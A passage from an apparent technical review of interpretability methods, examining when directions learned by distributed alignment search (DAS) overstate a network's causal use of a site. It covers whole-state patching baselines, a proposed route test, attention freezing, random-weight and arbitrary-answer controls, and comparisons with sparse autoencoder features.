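Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these predictions on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Of these tasks, 29 come from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark built from pairs of grammatical sentences, such as one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. The others include sentiment, facts about cities and IOI. For each task in each model, they trained one direction with each objective, starting from the same three random directions.

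They began at the readout, the residual stream at the last position after the last block. Only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits follow it. The input can affect the answer only through this state, so replacing all of it gives exactly T.

In 1,124 of the 1,168 usable combinations of task and model, some single direction had an effect significantly above T. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of those, with a median effect between 1.64 T and 3.00 T depending on the model. With the squared-error objective, the effect ended a median of 3.0% away from T. CDAS had a median effect between 0.91 T and 1.06 T depending on the model, although individual cases ranged from −0.15 T to 1.95 T. The starting directions and training pairs were the same, so the difference must come from the objective.

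In tasks with two possible answers, an angle computed from the training pairs, before training any direction, also predicted the largest possible effect, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% per model. These figures exclude Gemma-2, which compresses large logits and so fits the linear approximation less well. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole-state effect. The middle half of the angles ranged from 73.1 to 83.2 degrees, which corresponds to maxima of about 2.2 to 4.7 times. Most of the change that an input makes to the final state is therefore at right angles to the direction that decides between the two answers, so DAS can exceed T by a large margin.

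The exceptions also fit the explanation. The base answer is "ever" in 27 of the 28 cases where cross-entropy could have exceeded T but did not. The models gave that word a median probability of only 0.003 to 0.006, so lowering its logit further would increase z but barely improve cross-entropy. DAS therefore missed much of the available effect.

A second feature that changes along with the concept could also make DAS look inflated. In six of the agreement tasks, the noun changes together with its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". If the change of noun pushed the answer back, it would lower the whole-state effect but might not affect the learned direction. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases, and its median effects barely changed. The excess also persisted on held-out prompts.

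An effect below T does not rule out inflation when more dimensions are patched. On IOI with twenty names, the answers differ from pair to pair, and no single direction reached T in any model. DAS with one dimension had a median effect of 0.15 T to 0.23 T. With 16 dimensions, it exceeded T in every model, with effects from 1.13 T to 1.60 T.

### Results inside the network

Before the readout, most patched sites are partial cuts, since later layers can still read the base input from other positions. The whole-state effect G can therefore be larger or smaller than T. For example, in Makelov and colleagues' IOI test, Mary is the right answer to both prompts, so replacing the whole input would barely change the preference for Mary. Yet replacing the whole residual stream at the last token after layer 8 has an FLDD of 123.6%, because the patch brings in a signal about which name to avoid while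 the later heads still read the names in the base prompt's order. G is therefore the relevant reference for a direction at this site, and a researcher has to measure it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped 78 of the tasks in the six smallest models, which have at most one billion parameters. Each cell of a map is one region of the sentence, such as the verb, at one layer. To patch a cell, they replaced the residual stream at the region's last token. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 cells that the change in the input could reach. The median excess at those cells was 0.14 T.

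In the film-review example, the base prompt is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" and the source is a negative review. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole state at the verb in layer 10 has an effect of only about 0.1 T, while patching the learned direction there has an effect of 0.86 T. A researcher who saw only the result for the learned direction would probably conclude that the verb's state carries most of the sentiment at that layer.

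Patching the whole state at one position might underestimate what the network does there if the effect appears only together with a change elsewhere. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measure how much patching a cell adds when they patch one other region of the same layer with it. They define G* as the cell's effect in whichever context, alone or with another region, gave the strongest effect on the training pairs. Using this stricter reference changed little, and DAS still exceeded it at 15,998 cells.

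At 4,300 cells, DAS had a significant effect although G* was not significantly above zero. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these cells off-route. Noise in G* probably does not explain the result, because the upper end of its 95% interval had a median of 0.001 T. Patching the layer 8 MLP direction alone also has a clear effect, while patching the whole state has no effect in the same direction.

Most off-route effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T and nine in ten below 0.43 T. Few of these cells would look important alone, so the practical risk comes more from the inflated scores at other cells and the largest off-route effects than from the count of 4,300.

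### Freezing attention

Tanyel and Ayvaz test how a learned direction produces its extra effect by repeating the patch with every later attention weight fixed at its value in the base run. Later heads can still copy changed information from the patched position, but they attend to that position exactly as much as they did in the base run.

The math of inflation also applies to attention. Let a be the gradient of a head's attention score with respect to the patched state. Whole-state patching changes the score by a·Δ, and patching along d changes it by (a·d)(d·Δ). If the score doesn't depend on the change between the two inputs, a·Δ is zero and whole-state patching doesn't change the score. But patching along the direction halfway between a and Δ still raises it by ½‖a‖‖Δ‖.

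A moderate rise in a position's score can greatly increase the attention it receives, because attention weights depend exponentially on scores. If a position receives 1% of a head's attention, raising its score by 4.6 gives it about half, provided the other scores stay the same. The head then copies far more from the patched position than it would in either unpatched run.

In the film review, freezing attention reduced the learned direction's effect at the verb from 0.86 T to 0.09 T, about the same as the effect of patching the whole state. Freezing removed 39% of the effect of DAS summed over all cells, and 58% of the amount by which it exceeded the effect of whole-state patching. It removed 75% of the effect at off-route cells but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

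These shares vary by task. Freezing removed a median of 57% to 72% of the DAS effect per model on two kinds of long-distance grammatical dependency, but only 16% to 26% on agreement. Freezing removes nothing at the readout because no attention layer follows it. The excess there therefore comes from the geometry alone.

A faithful effect can also work through attention, as on IOI, so a large attention share does not prove that the effect is an artefact. The formula for attention scores accurately describes the first layer that reads the patched state, but it predicts which cells depend most on attention no better than simple measures such as the size of Δ.

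### Changing the target inside the network

The squared-error objective that ended close to T at the readout does not remove the excess at earlier sites. When the target was T, its effect exceeded that of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 T over all cells, compared with 0.11 T for cross-entropy. A cell usually carries only part of the total effect, so if patching a direction there produces an effect of T, the rest must come from something other than what the cell carries.

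CDAS has the same problem, because its target is the output of the complete source run. Of the 4,630 cells where G* was not significantly above zero, CDAS produced off-route effects at 3,720, cross-entropy at 4,300, and the squared error aimed at T at 4,354. Matching the source distribution therefore limits overshooting at the readout but does little to prevent off-route effects at a site that contributes nothing to that distribution.

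When Tanyel and Ayvaz used each cell's own G as the target in the squared error, the learned effects followed G closely. A straight line fitted across the cells had a slope of 0.91 and an intercept of zero.

They also found an inflated effect without training a direction. Over all cells outside IOI, patching along the difference between class averages gave 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between those two gave 2.11 times.

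Using G as the target controls the size of the effect, but the effect may still not take the network's normal route. In the three-unit network, the squared error relative to G would be zero for both the third unit and (1, 1, 0)/√2.

### A benchmark ranking that rewards larger effects

The choice of objective also matters for published comparisons. Arora and colleagues benchmarked seven ways of finding a direction in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each intervention by its log odds-ratio, the change in z that the patch causes. For each method, they took the score of the highest-scoring region in every layer and averaged these scores over the layers.

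DAS scored highest at every model size. In the one-billion-parameter model, it averaged 10.74, compared with 3.66 for a linear probe and 3.17 for the difference between class averages. Arora and colleagues concluded that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features".

They also cautioned that DAS is the only one of the seven methods that trains on the effect of the patch. To see how much that helped, they replaced the correct answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", retrained, and subtracted the resulting score from the original. In the same model, the difference was 3.34 for DAS and 4.24 for the probe. They therefore suggested that access to the model's outputs accounts for much of DAS's advantage.

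Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores with those for whole-state patching, a baseline Arora and colleagues had included. The median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times the baseline, depending on model size. They also found that the released code passed the base and source token positions in the wrong order, so the intervention could read the wrong token in 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS exceeded whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods exceeded it in 76 of 600 entries.

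They corrected the order and reran the affected tasks on five of the smaller models. The score for the difference between class averages rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and the probes reached 96–100%. DAS remained at 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score. DAS therefore still ranks first, but the ranking is harder to read as one of accuracy, because two of the simpler methods already recover nearly all of the whole-state effect. Better regions don't explain DAS's lead, since whole-state patching did about as well at the regions where DAS scored highest as it did at its own best regions.

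Whole-state patching agrees better with one of the benchmark's case studies, which concerns sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". These can continue with "any" because of the word "No". Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace the information that "any" is allowed from the start of the sentence to "that", then to the auxiliary verb, and finally to the main verb. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's reconstruction, the strongest whole-state effects follow the same path.

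But DAS also has a strong effect at "No" after the information has moved to other positions. Its effect there is 1.1 T to 1.4 T from layer 6 to layer 8, while whole-state patching gives at most 0.06 T even in its best context. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect. The model would seem to rely on the state at "No" well into the middle layers if we looked only at the DAS map.

A score above 100% can also come from sampling error. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges et al., 2024) reported that a DAS direction for sentiment scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4B. The paper's code patches every position of a layer, so patching the whole state would score exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran it and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Because the interval includes 100%, this is not reliable evidence that the direction scores higher than the whole state.

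### The route test

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn the comparison into a procedure for a single cell, which they call the route test. It works for a direction from any method:

1. Measure the direction's effect e on test pairs.
2. Measure G*, choosing its context on the training pairs and measuring the effect on the test pairs.
3. Measure e again with all later attention weights frozen at their values in the base run.
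4. Compute 95% intervals by resampling the test pairs.
5. If the interval for G* is above zero, report the ratio e/G*. If the interval for the ratio is above 1, treat the excess as a result of the chosen direction, not as stronger evidence about the site.
6. If the interval for G* is not above zero but the intervals for e and e − G* both are, mark the cell as off-route. Don't take e as evidence that the network uses the site.
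7. If neither case applies, report both effects and conclude that there is no evidence that the network uses the cell.

For the verb in the film review, the report looks like this:

| Cell | e | G* | e/G* | e with attention frozen | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 T | 0.102 T (0.093–0.110) | 8.5 (7.8–9.3) | 0.09 T | excess, mostly through attention |

Once the context for G* is chosen, the test requires at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients, so it takes less compute than training the direction. It compares two measured effects, so it doesn't depend on the first-order theory.

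The procedure requires a graded score. IIA can hide an excess, because a patch that barely changes the answer counts the same as one that changes it by a wide margin. At the readout, DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. In 317 of those, both DAS and whole-state patching had 100% accuracy.

### Where the comparison gives the wrong impression

The original example of an illusory direction passes the test. In the three-unit network, patching (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by 4, as much as patching the whole hidden layer, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for the third unit, which the network does use. Whole-state patching detects effects larger than that of patching the whole layer, so it can miss an illusory direction whose effect is the same size.

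The result depends on which parts of the model the site includes. If the site is only the first two units, patching its whole state has no effect, so the illusory direction is easy to spot. The layer 8 MLP is similar to this smaller site because the true name-order signal bypasses it through the residual stream. If Makelov and colleagues had used a site that also included the signal's normal path, patching the whole state could have had a large enough effect to hide the problem. So the check is most informative at a component that the normal signal can bypass.

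Comparing a direction with the whole state can also wrongly count against a direction that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues have good independent evidence that the model uses the name-order direction in the residual stream after layer 8. Yet patching that direction gives an FLDD of 140.7%, which is 1.14 times the 123.6% from patching the whole state, and an IIA of 74.8% against 54.8%. Most of the excess disappears when they patch only the part that the three name movers read. DAS may have found a direction that the model uses and tilted it slightly to get a larger effect. An excess of this size is a reason to discount the score, but not to reject the direction.

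Whole-state patching also measures only the net effect of a site. If later layers read two parts of a state and their effects always cancel, replacing both parts does not change the output. In Grant and colleagues' network with four hidden units, the output depends on each of the first two units, but patching both together has no effect. Makelov and colleagues note that we can also describe the illusion as two subspaces that carry the concept with opposite effects. They consider it implausible that most MLPs between two communicating components would contain such a balanced pair, while Wu and colleagues are more willing to count such effects as real causal structure. A whole-state effect of zero is compatible with both descriptions.

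Even G* can miss part of what the network does. It covers only the last token of each region and at most one other region, so it would not detect information that affects the answer only through three regions together. This matters most in step 6 of the route test, where a missed effect would make a researcher wrongly call a cell off-route.

The theory is less reliable inside the network than at the readout. At 4,894 cells, at least one trained DAS direction exceeded the maximum that Tanyel and Ayvaz had calculated from M, and freezing attention removed 85% of the effect at those cells. The calculated excess ranked the cells only moderately well (its average rank correlation with the measured excess was 0.62). The sum rule requires the parts to be orthogonal. Sparse autoencoder features generally aren't, so their separate effects need not add up to the whole-state effect, even to first order.

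## New prompts and random-weight controls

Whole-state patching measures how large an effect the network itself produces at a site, but a learned direction also depends on the prompts used to train it. Researchers therefore patch on prompts from outside the training set to test whether the direction works more generally. Even if it does, the method might have found an equally effective direction in a layer, or a whole network, that does nothing for the task. To check this, researchers repeat the search with random weights or arbitrary answers.

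### What makes a prompt new

Nearly every study holds out some data for testing, but how much the test data differs from the training data varies a lot. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama-3.1-8B adds months, weekdays and hours, draws 4,096 random pairs of prompts for each task, trains DAS on 3,584 of them and tests on the other 512. Because the data is split by pair, the same prompt can appear in both sets, paired with a different prompt in each.

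In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues train on 400 pairs and test on 100 others. They generate both sets by filling one template's slots from the same word lists, so the test pairs are mostly new combinations of words seen in training.

The IOI test by Makelov and colleagues is stricter. They divide 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places about equally between training and testing, and use two sentence templates for training and a third for testing. But all three templates introduce the two names at the same token positions and end just before the name the model must supply, so a direction can pass without working on sentences with a different structure.

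### Directions that fit only a few prompts

Makelov and colleagues expected small training sets to cause serious overfitting. DAS trained on only a few activation vectors might find a direction that works on those vectors in any layer. To test this, they built a version of IOI with only two names and one template. They trained one direction per layer on it, in both the MLPs and the residual stream, and repeated the search on the full training set for comparison.

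Directions trained on two names overfit, with a much higher FLDD on their training prompts than on the full test set. The FLDD was still highest in layer 8, high in the neighbouring layers, and low elsewhere, so the overfitting didn't make every layer look important. On this task, then, a small training set mostly inflated the score in layers where DAS could also find a direction that generalises.

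The experiments on factual recall are more vulnerable because each direction is learned from only one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction which only forces one answer matches a trivial causal model that returns the source fact's answer whatever the input. They recommend training DAS on many examples and testing it on different ones.

The objection is a good one because a single pair almost always has a direction that works to some extent. To first order, the best direction for one pair has an effect of ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖), where w is the gradient of the logit difference and Δ is the difference between the two states. In these experiments, patching the whole MLP had almost no effect, so w·Δ must have been close to zero. The largest possible effect then depends almost entirely on the lengths of w and Δ. The patches' success across many layers is therefore weak evidence about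 where the model recalls facts, as Makelov and colleagues also conclude.

But following the advice would require a different experiment, because a single direction cannot easily represent many different answers. On IOI with twenty names, for example, one-dimensional DAS produced only about a fifth of the total effect. A test on many landmarks would need either a larger subspace or a concept with two values.

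IOI avoids the problem of the trivial causal model, because a patch there cannot succeed by copying the source run's answer.

### An illusory direction can generalise

Makelov and colleagues called the direction in the layer 8 MLP illusory even though it had passed a test on new prompts. Its FLDD of 46.7% was measured on a test set with new names, objects, places and a new template. Overfitting therefore can't explain the effect, and testing on new prompts doesn't reveal that the direction is illusory.

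In the three-unit network, no choice of test inputs would help, because the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works for every pair of inputs. We could learn the direction from inputs between 0 and 1, test it on inputs in the thousands, and still get an IIA of 100%.

The same reasoning applies to an MLP. The cross term changes the MLP's output by (v_null·Δ)W_out v_row. The vector W_out v_row is the same on every prompt, and v_null·Δ has the right sign whenever the null-space part of the state follows name order. New names would stop the patch from working only if they made the null-space part stop following name order or changed how later layers respond.

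Tanyel and Ayvaz put this in general terms. Let e_ε(d) be the effect of patching along d on prompts about entity ε, such as a particular city. They split it into

e_ε(d) = s(d) + r_ε(d)

where s(d) is the average over all entities and r_ε(d) is what is specific to one of them. If the test entities are new but come from the same distribution, the specific parts average out to zero. The shared part remains, and it includes any artificial effect that the patch has on every entity. If a direction makes later heads attend more to the patched position whatever the city, testing on new cities won't remove that effect.

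They checked this at the readout, where the total effect T is known exactly. Some tasks come from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities, such as the language spoken in a city, and others are grammatical constructions from Kumon and Yanaka (2026). For each test set, they counted the cases (one task in one model) in which the strongest direction found on the training pairs had an effect above T on the test pairs. They then counted how many of those cases also had an effect above T when they used the direction found by DAS with cross-entropy.

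| Test pairs | Cases where the strongest direction exceeds T | Of these, DAS also exceeds T |
|---|---|---|
| IOI with two names, new templates | 13 | 13 |
| RAVEL, test prompts | 224 | 223 |
| Kumon and Yanaka, no sentences shared with training | 196 | 172 |
| Kumon and Yanaka, different constructions | 97 of 210 | 90 |
| film-review direction tested on another sentiment template | 60 of 121 | 54 |

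The excess barely changes on new prompts of the same kind as the training pairs. It often disappears when the test pairs have a different construction or template, and the median effect of DAS falls to 0.45 T on the different constructions and 0.83 T on the other sentiment template. But in about half of these cases, even the strongest direction from the training pairs no longer has an effect above T. Harder tests therefore remove the excess mainly in cases where DAS has none left to find.

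A drop in a patch's effect on unfamiliar sentences is also hard to interpret. The model may represent the concept differently in the new construction, so a direction could fail there even if the model uses it in the old one. Grant and colleagues found that more natural patches transferred slightly better in a synthetic task, but a failure to transfer doesn't show that a patch used a hidden pathway. It mainly limits how broadly a researcher can describe the direction.

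### Transfer of steering vectors

Some 2026 studies test transfer to prompts that differ more from those used to find the direction, though they use steering vectors instead of patches. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) learned directions for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, from questions about either language processing or politics, then applied each direction to the other subject. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 conditions, and in nine of them the confidence interval excluded zero. Directions for hallucination also transferred to 150 questions from TruthfulQA, with a clear effect in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions.

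*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that in Gemma-3 12B, the size of a vector's effect depended mainly on the setting where it was tested rather than the one where it was learned. Vectors often worked in a new setting even if they had no effect in the one where they were learned.

Results like these provide little evidence about whether a model uses a direction in ordinary runs. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, whether or not the model's own states vary along it. In the three-unit network, adding 1 to the second unit raises the output by 2 on every input, although that unit is 0 in every ordinary run. A steering vector along a dormant direction can therefore transfer perfectly. Good transfer shows that later layers respond to the vector in many contexts, but for a model to use a direction, its own states must also vary along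 it in ordinary runs.

### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues argue that illusory directions are a predictable result of an MLP's position in a transformer. If one component writes a concept into the residual stream and a later one reads it, any MLP between them should contain both parts of an illusory direction, even if that MLP plays no role in the task. If the later component reads the concept along a direction g, the part that affects the output is the hidden direction W_out⁺g, since W_out W_out⁺g = g.

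The part that follows the concept depends on how much information survives the MLP's nonlinearity. The good linear fit between activations before the nonlinearity and their null-space parts afterwards is the main evidence that enough survives. Makelov and colleagues add two tests with directions chosen at random in the residual stream of GPT-2 small:

- They trained a linear regression to recover the stream's projection on the random direction from the MLP's hidden activations. On held-out data it explained 71% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between runs.
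- They shifted the stream slightly forwards or backwards along the random direction and trained a classifier to tell which from the hidden activations. With a shift of one thousandth of the stream's typical length, it was right 83% of the time. With a shift of one tenth, it was right 99.6% of the time.

Since the directions were random, there was no reason to expect the MLP to preserve them. But both tests use the full hidden state, including the part that affects W_out's output, so they support the argument less directly than the null-space fit does.

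The argument also shows that such directions exist without showing how strong they are. For an equal mix of a unit null-space direction d and the rescaled W_out⁺g, with g of length 1, the patch moves the MLP's output along g by

½ (d·Δ) / ‖W_out⁺g‖

if the states don't already differ along W_out⁺g. The effect is large only if the concept causes a large difference along d and W_out can write g without needing a very large hidden activation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller than that of changing the concept in the input.

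They demonstrated the problem in only two settings, IOI and factual recall, so how often it occurs in practice is still partly a prediction. The small scores that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLPs fit that prediction, because they appear only in layers 7 to 9, where heads write and start to read the name-order signal. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common, but they object to calling them illusions.

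### Repeating the search with a random MLP

If an illusory direction depends on the MLP's position rather than on anything it has learned, DAS should also find one in an MLP with random weights.

Makelov and colleagues tested this at layer 8. They sampled random weights and biases for a second MLP, scaled so that its output had the same length as the real MLP's. Replacing the real MLP might have damaged the model's text, so they left it in place and ran the random MLP beside it on the same input. For each patch, they added only the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. They then trained DAS on the random MLP's hidden activations.

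The resulting direction reduced the model's preference for the right name more than the direction in the real MLP did. In this setup the random MLP contributes nothing to an unpatched run, so the model cannot be using it and the whole effect must come from the patch. This is some of the clearest evidence in the dispute because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what the real MLP does.

We can do something similar in the three-unit network by deleting the third unit, the only one that normally carries the input to the output. What remains is

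x → (x, 0) → 0·x + 2·0 = 0

so the network now outputs 0 whatever the input. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0) to (3, 2) and the output from 0 to 4. The output changes by 4, exactly as it did when the network still worked.

A random-weight control gives a baseline for the effect DAS can produce at a site without the trained weights there. The direction DAS finds in the real layer 8 MLP doesn't exceed that baseline, so the patching score at this site is no evidence that the MLP carries name order. This doesn't prove that the MLP is irrelevant, since DAS could probably also find a strong direction in a random copy of an MLP that matters.

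It also randomises only one layer. The heads that write the name-order signal and the heads that read it keep their trained weights, and the illusory direction depends on both sets of heads. Randomising the whole model measures how much DAS can achieve when the network has learned nothing. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote CausalGym's observation that DAS has a causal effect at every stage of training, including in a model that "has just been initialised". So an effect above zero doesn't show that the network has learned anything about the task, and a researcher has to compare its size with the effect in the untrained model.

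Patching along a random direction is a much weaker control, because almost any trained direction will beat it, whether or not the model uses that direction. To first order, patching a random direction in a state with D dimensions has on average 1/D of the effect of patching the whole state, which is about 0.13% in GPT-2's residual stream. In CausalGym, random directions scored between 0.01 and 0.05, while DAS scored between 3.94 and 10.74.

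### Asking for arbitrary answers

Another control keeps the trained network but changes the answers the patch must produce. Researchers first used such control tasks on probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, to find out how much a probe could learn by itself. Arora and colleagues applied the idea to patching by retraining with the arbitrary answers "dog" and "give". They define a method's selectivity as its ordinary score minus its score with these answers.

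| Pythia model | DAS score | DAS selectivity | Probe score | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

In models with at least 160 million parameters, the linear probe is more selective than DAS, even though its score is much lower. A probe's selectivity can exceed its score because its score with the arbitrary answers can be negative. The share of the DAS score that remains after subtracting its score with the arbitrary answers falls from 47% in the smallest model to 25% in the largest. DAS can therefore get between half and three quarters of its usual score while producing answers that make no sense in the sentence.

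This is the same ability that produces an illusory direction. To make the model answer "dog" for a singular subject and "give" for a plural one, the patch still has to read the subject's number from the state and connect it to an output the model would not normally produce. A high control score shows that DAS can make such connections, but not that it did so when trained on the correct answers.

Subtracting the control score doesn't isolate the model's contribution either. Suppose the gradient for the arbitrary answers is as long as the gradient for the correct ones but at right angles to Δ. To first order, the strongest direction has an effect of ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖) with the correct answers and ½‖w‖‖Δ‖ with the arbitrary ones, so its selectivity is the difference, ½w·Δ. Whole-state patching has no effect on the arbitrary answers, so its selectivity is w·Δ. An ideal effect-seeking method would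 therefore be half as selective as whole-state patching, even if the model used the concept at that site.

The published figures roughly agree with this. For each task, Tanyel and Ayvaz divided DAS's selectivity by that of whole-state patching, then took the median at each model size. The medians ranged from 0.52 to 1.70 and were above 1 only for the two smallest models. The comparison is approximate because the real gradients may not have equal lengths and the benchmark's error with token positions affects most of its tasks.

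Tanyel and Ayvaz also point out that these controls apply to a whole task or a whole network. A control task shows whether the score falls when the answers are arbitrary, and an untrained network shows whether training increases the effect. A direction could pass both controls and still have an effect at a particular word and layer where patching the whole state does nothing. A researcher making a claim about a single site therefore still needs to patch the whole state there.

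### Maps flexible enough to fit any network

So far, the patch has always replaced a linear part of the state, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when the maps need not be linear.

Sutter and colleagues describe a patch with an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns the hidden state h into a new set of variables φ(h). The researcher replaces some of these variables with their values from the source run and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. In DAS, φ is a rotation. They also allow φ to be non-linear, and prove that under fairly weak assumptions this makes it possible to align any network perfectly with any algorithm for the same task.

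Two of the assumptions explain much of the result. Input-injectivity means, roughly, that different inputs lead to different hidden states, so a flexible enough map can recover everything about the input. Output-surjectivity means that every possible output has some hidden state that produces it, so the map can send a patched state to one that gives the required output. An illusory direction uses a simpler form of the same combination, joining a part of the state that varies with the concept to a part that can change the answer.

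Sutter and colleagues showed the theorem's practical consequences by using more flexible maps to repeat the original DAS experiment, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. They reached an IIA of over 80% even in networks with random weights. In trained networks, linear DAS had aligned the hypothesised algorithm more easily with the first layer than with later ones, but this difference disappeared with the more flexible maps. A researcher using such maps would lose the evidence about where the network performs each step.

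On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% in randomly initialised language models. They also aligned the IOI algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. A perfect score in these cases cannot show that the network implements the algorithm, because the map accounts for the score.

As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect IIA. Comparing how complex a map trained and random networks need may therefore be more informative than comparing their best scores. But Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss concepts that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, every hypothesis succeeds.

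*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses several safeguards against this problem. It restricts DAS to a linear subspace with orthonormal directions and reports how far its results exceed those from a random subspace and from a baseline for what a patch achieves without the proposed mechanism. It also tests whether the subspace transfers between types of prompt, and whether separate subspaces control what the model reports and how it reasons. The paper argues that an overfitted direction would be unlikely to pass the last two tests.

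That is a reasonable defence against overfitting, but a direction can be illusory without being overfitted. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the three-unit network is linear, has three times the average effect of a random direction, and works on every pair of inputs.

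## Comparison with sparse autoencoder features

A direction learned by DAS can pass many tests and still be illusory, because DAS trains it only on the effects of patching along it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a separate set of directions without selecting them for their effect on an answer. If a patched direction matches one of these, that might be evidence that the model represents something along it in ordinary runs.

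### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

To train an SAE, researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation a at one site. The SAE converts each activation into a list of feature activations f and then back into an approximation â:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is an encoder vector, which determines how strongly one feature fires. Each column of W_dec is a decoder vector of length 1, the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Training minimises

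‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_j

averaged over the recorded activations. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second keeps most features at zero on any given input. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions.

Activations barely vary along a dormant direction, so a feature there would barely reduce an SAE's reconstruction error, and a trained SAE should not contain one. DAS can use a dormant direction whenever it helps to change the output. This difference is the main reason to expect that comparing a patched direction with SAE features will help detect dormant directions. But activations may vary a great deal along a disconnected direction, and an SAE may learn a feature for it because the SAE's loss does not depend on whether later layers use the direction.

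### Comparing a direction with the dictionary

The comparison for a learned direction v has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between v and every decoder and encoder vector, and record the largest. Repeat this for random vectors.
2. Find how few features are needed to rebuild v. A greedy search picks the closest feature, subtracts its contribution, and continues with what remains.
3. Check whether those features fire on the prompts where the concept is present.
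4. Patch those features between runs, and compare the effect with that of patching v.

The baseline in step 1 must account for the size of the dictionary. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, the largest of 25,000 similarities between random vectors is about 0.15, compared with 0.03 for a typical pair. In an MLP's hidden layer, which has 3,072 dimensions, the largest is about 0.08. Random vectors with the same covariance as the model's activations give a stricter baseline, because features and learned directions both tend to lie in the directions where the activations vary most.

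Decoder vectors are a better comparison than encoder vectors. In the three-unit network, the second unit is 0 on every input, so the encoder's weight on it could take any value without changing the reconstruction loss.

In step 2, a large dictionary can rebuild nearly any direction if the researcher allows enough features. Even for a random vector in the residual stream, the ten closest of 25,000 random features would account for roughly a fifth of its squared length. Rebuilding a direction from a few features is therefore informative only if the same number of features does much worse on random vectors.

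Steps 3 and 4 need definitions of "fires on the right prompts" and "patches a feature". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, supply both. For the first they use the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of prompts activating the feature that have the property) and recall R (the share of prompts with the property that activate it):

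F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For a property with two equally common values, such as name order, a feature that fires on every prompt has an F1 of 0.67. This is above the 0.6 cut-off in one of the paper's tests, so a researcher checking name order needs a higher one.

To patch SAE features, they remove some of those active in the base run from the base activation and add some that are active in the source run, changing at most k features in total. A greedy search chooses the set that brings the activation closest to the source activation. They edit the original activation because starting from the SAE's reconstruction gave worse results, which is unsurprising given that reconstructions fall outside the natural distribution.

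### SAE features on the indirect object task

Makelov and colleagues used these tools to compare SAE features with supervised directions on IOI. For the supervised directions, they computed a vector for each value of an attribute by averaging the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average. The attributes were the subject's name, the indirect object's name, and the order of the names. To change an attribute, they subtracted the vector for its old value and added the vector for its new one.

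These simple edits worked well. More than 80% of the time, an edit at one stage of the circuit led the model to the same prediction as substituting the activations from a prompt that really had the new value.

They then trained SAEs at every site in the IOI circuit, some on IOI prompts and some on OpenWebText. With the SAEs trained on IOI prompts, editing two to six features could change the name order, but edits changed the indirect object's name only slightly. With the SAEs trained on OpenWebText, an edit often had to change 32 or more features to have a clear effect, and edits that large often removed nearly all of the SAE's reconstruction.

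As a control, Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on IOI prompts with the decoder vectors frozen at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts, but about as well as the SAEs trained on web text. So for controlling this task, features learned from general text were no better than sparse sums of random directions fitted to the task. Makelov and colleagues did not tune the SAEs exhaustively, and better-tuned SAEs might beat the control.

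Many features in the web-text SAEs did fire on recognisable properties of the prompts, in line with the known roles of the heads. A researcher who stopped at step 3 would therefore view these SAEs much more favourably than one who also carried out step 4.

### Benchmarks that include DAS

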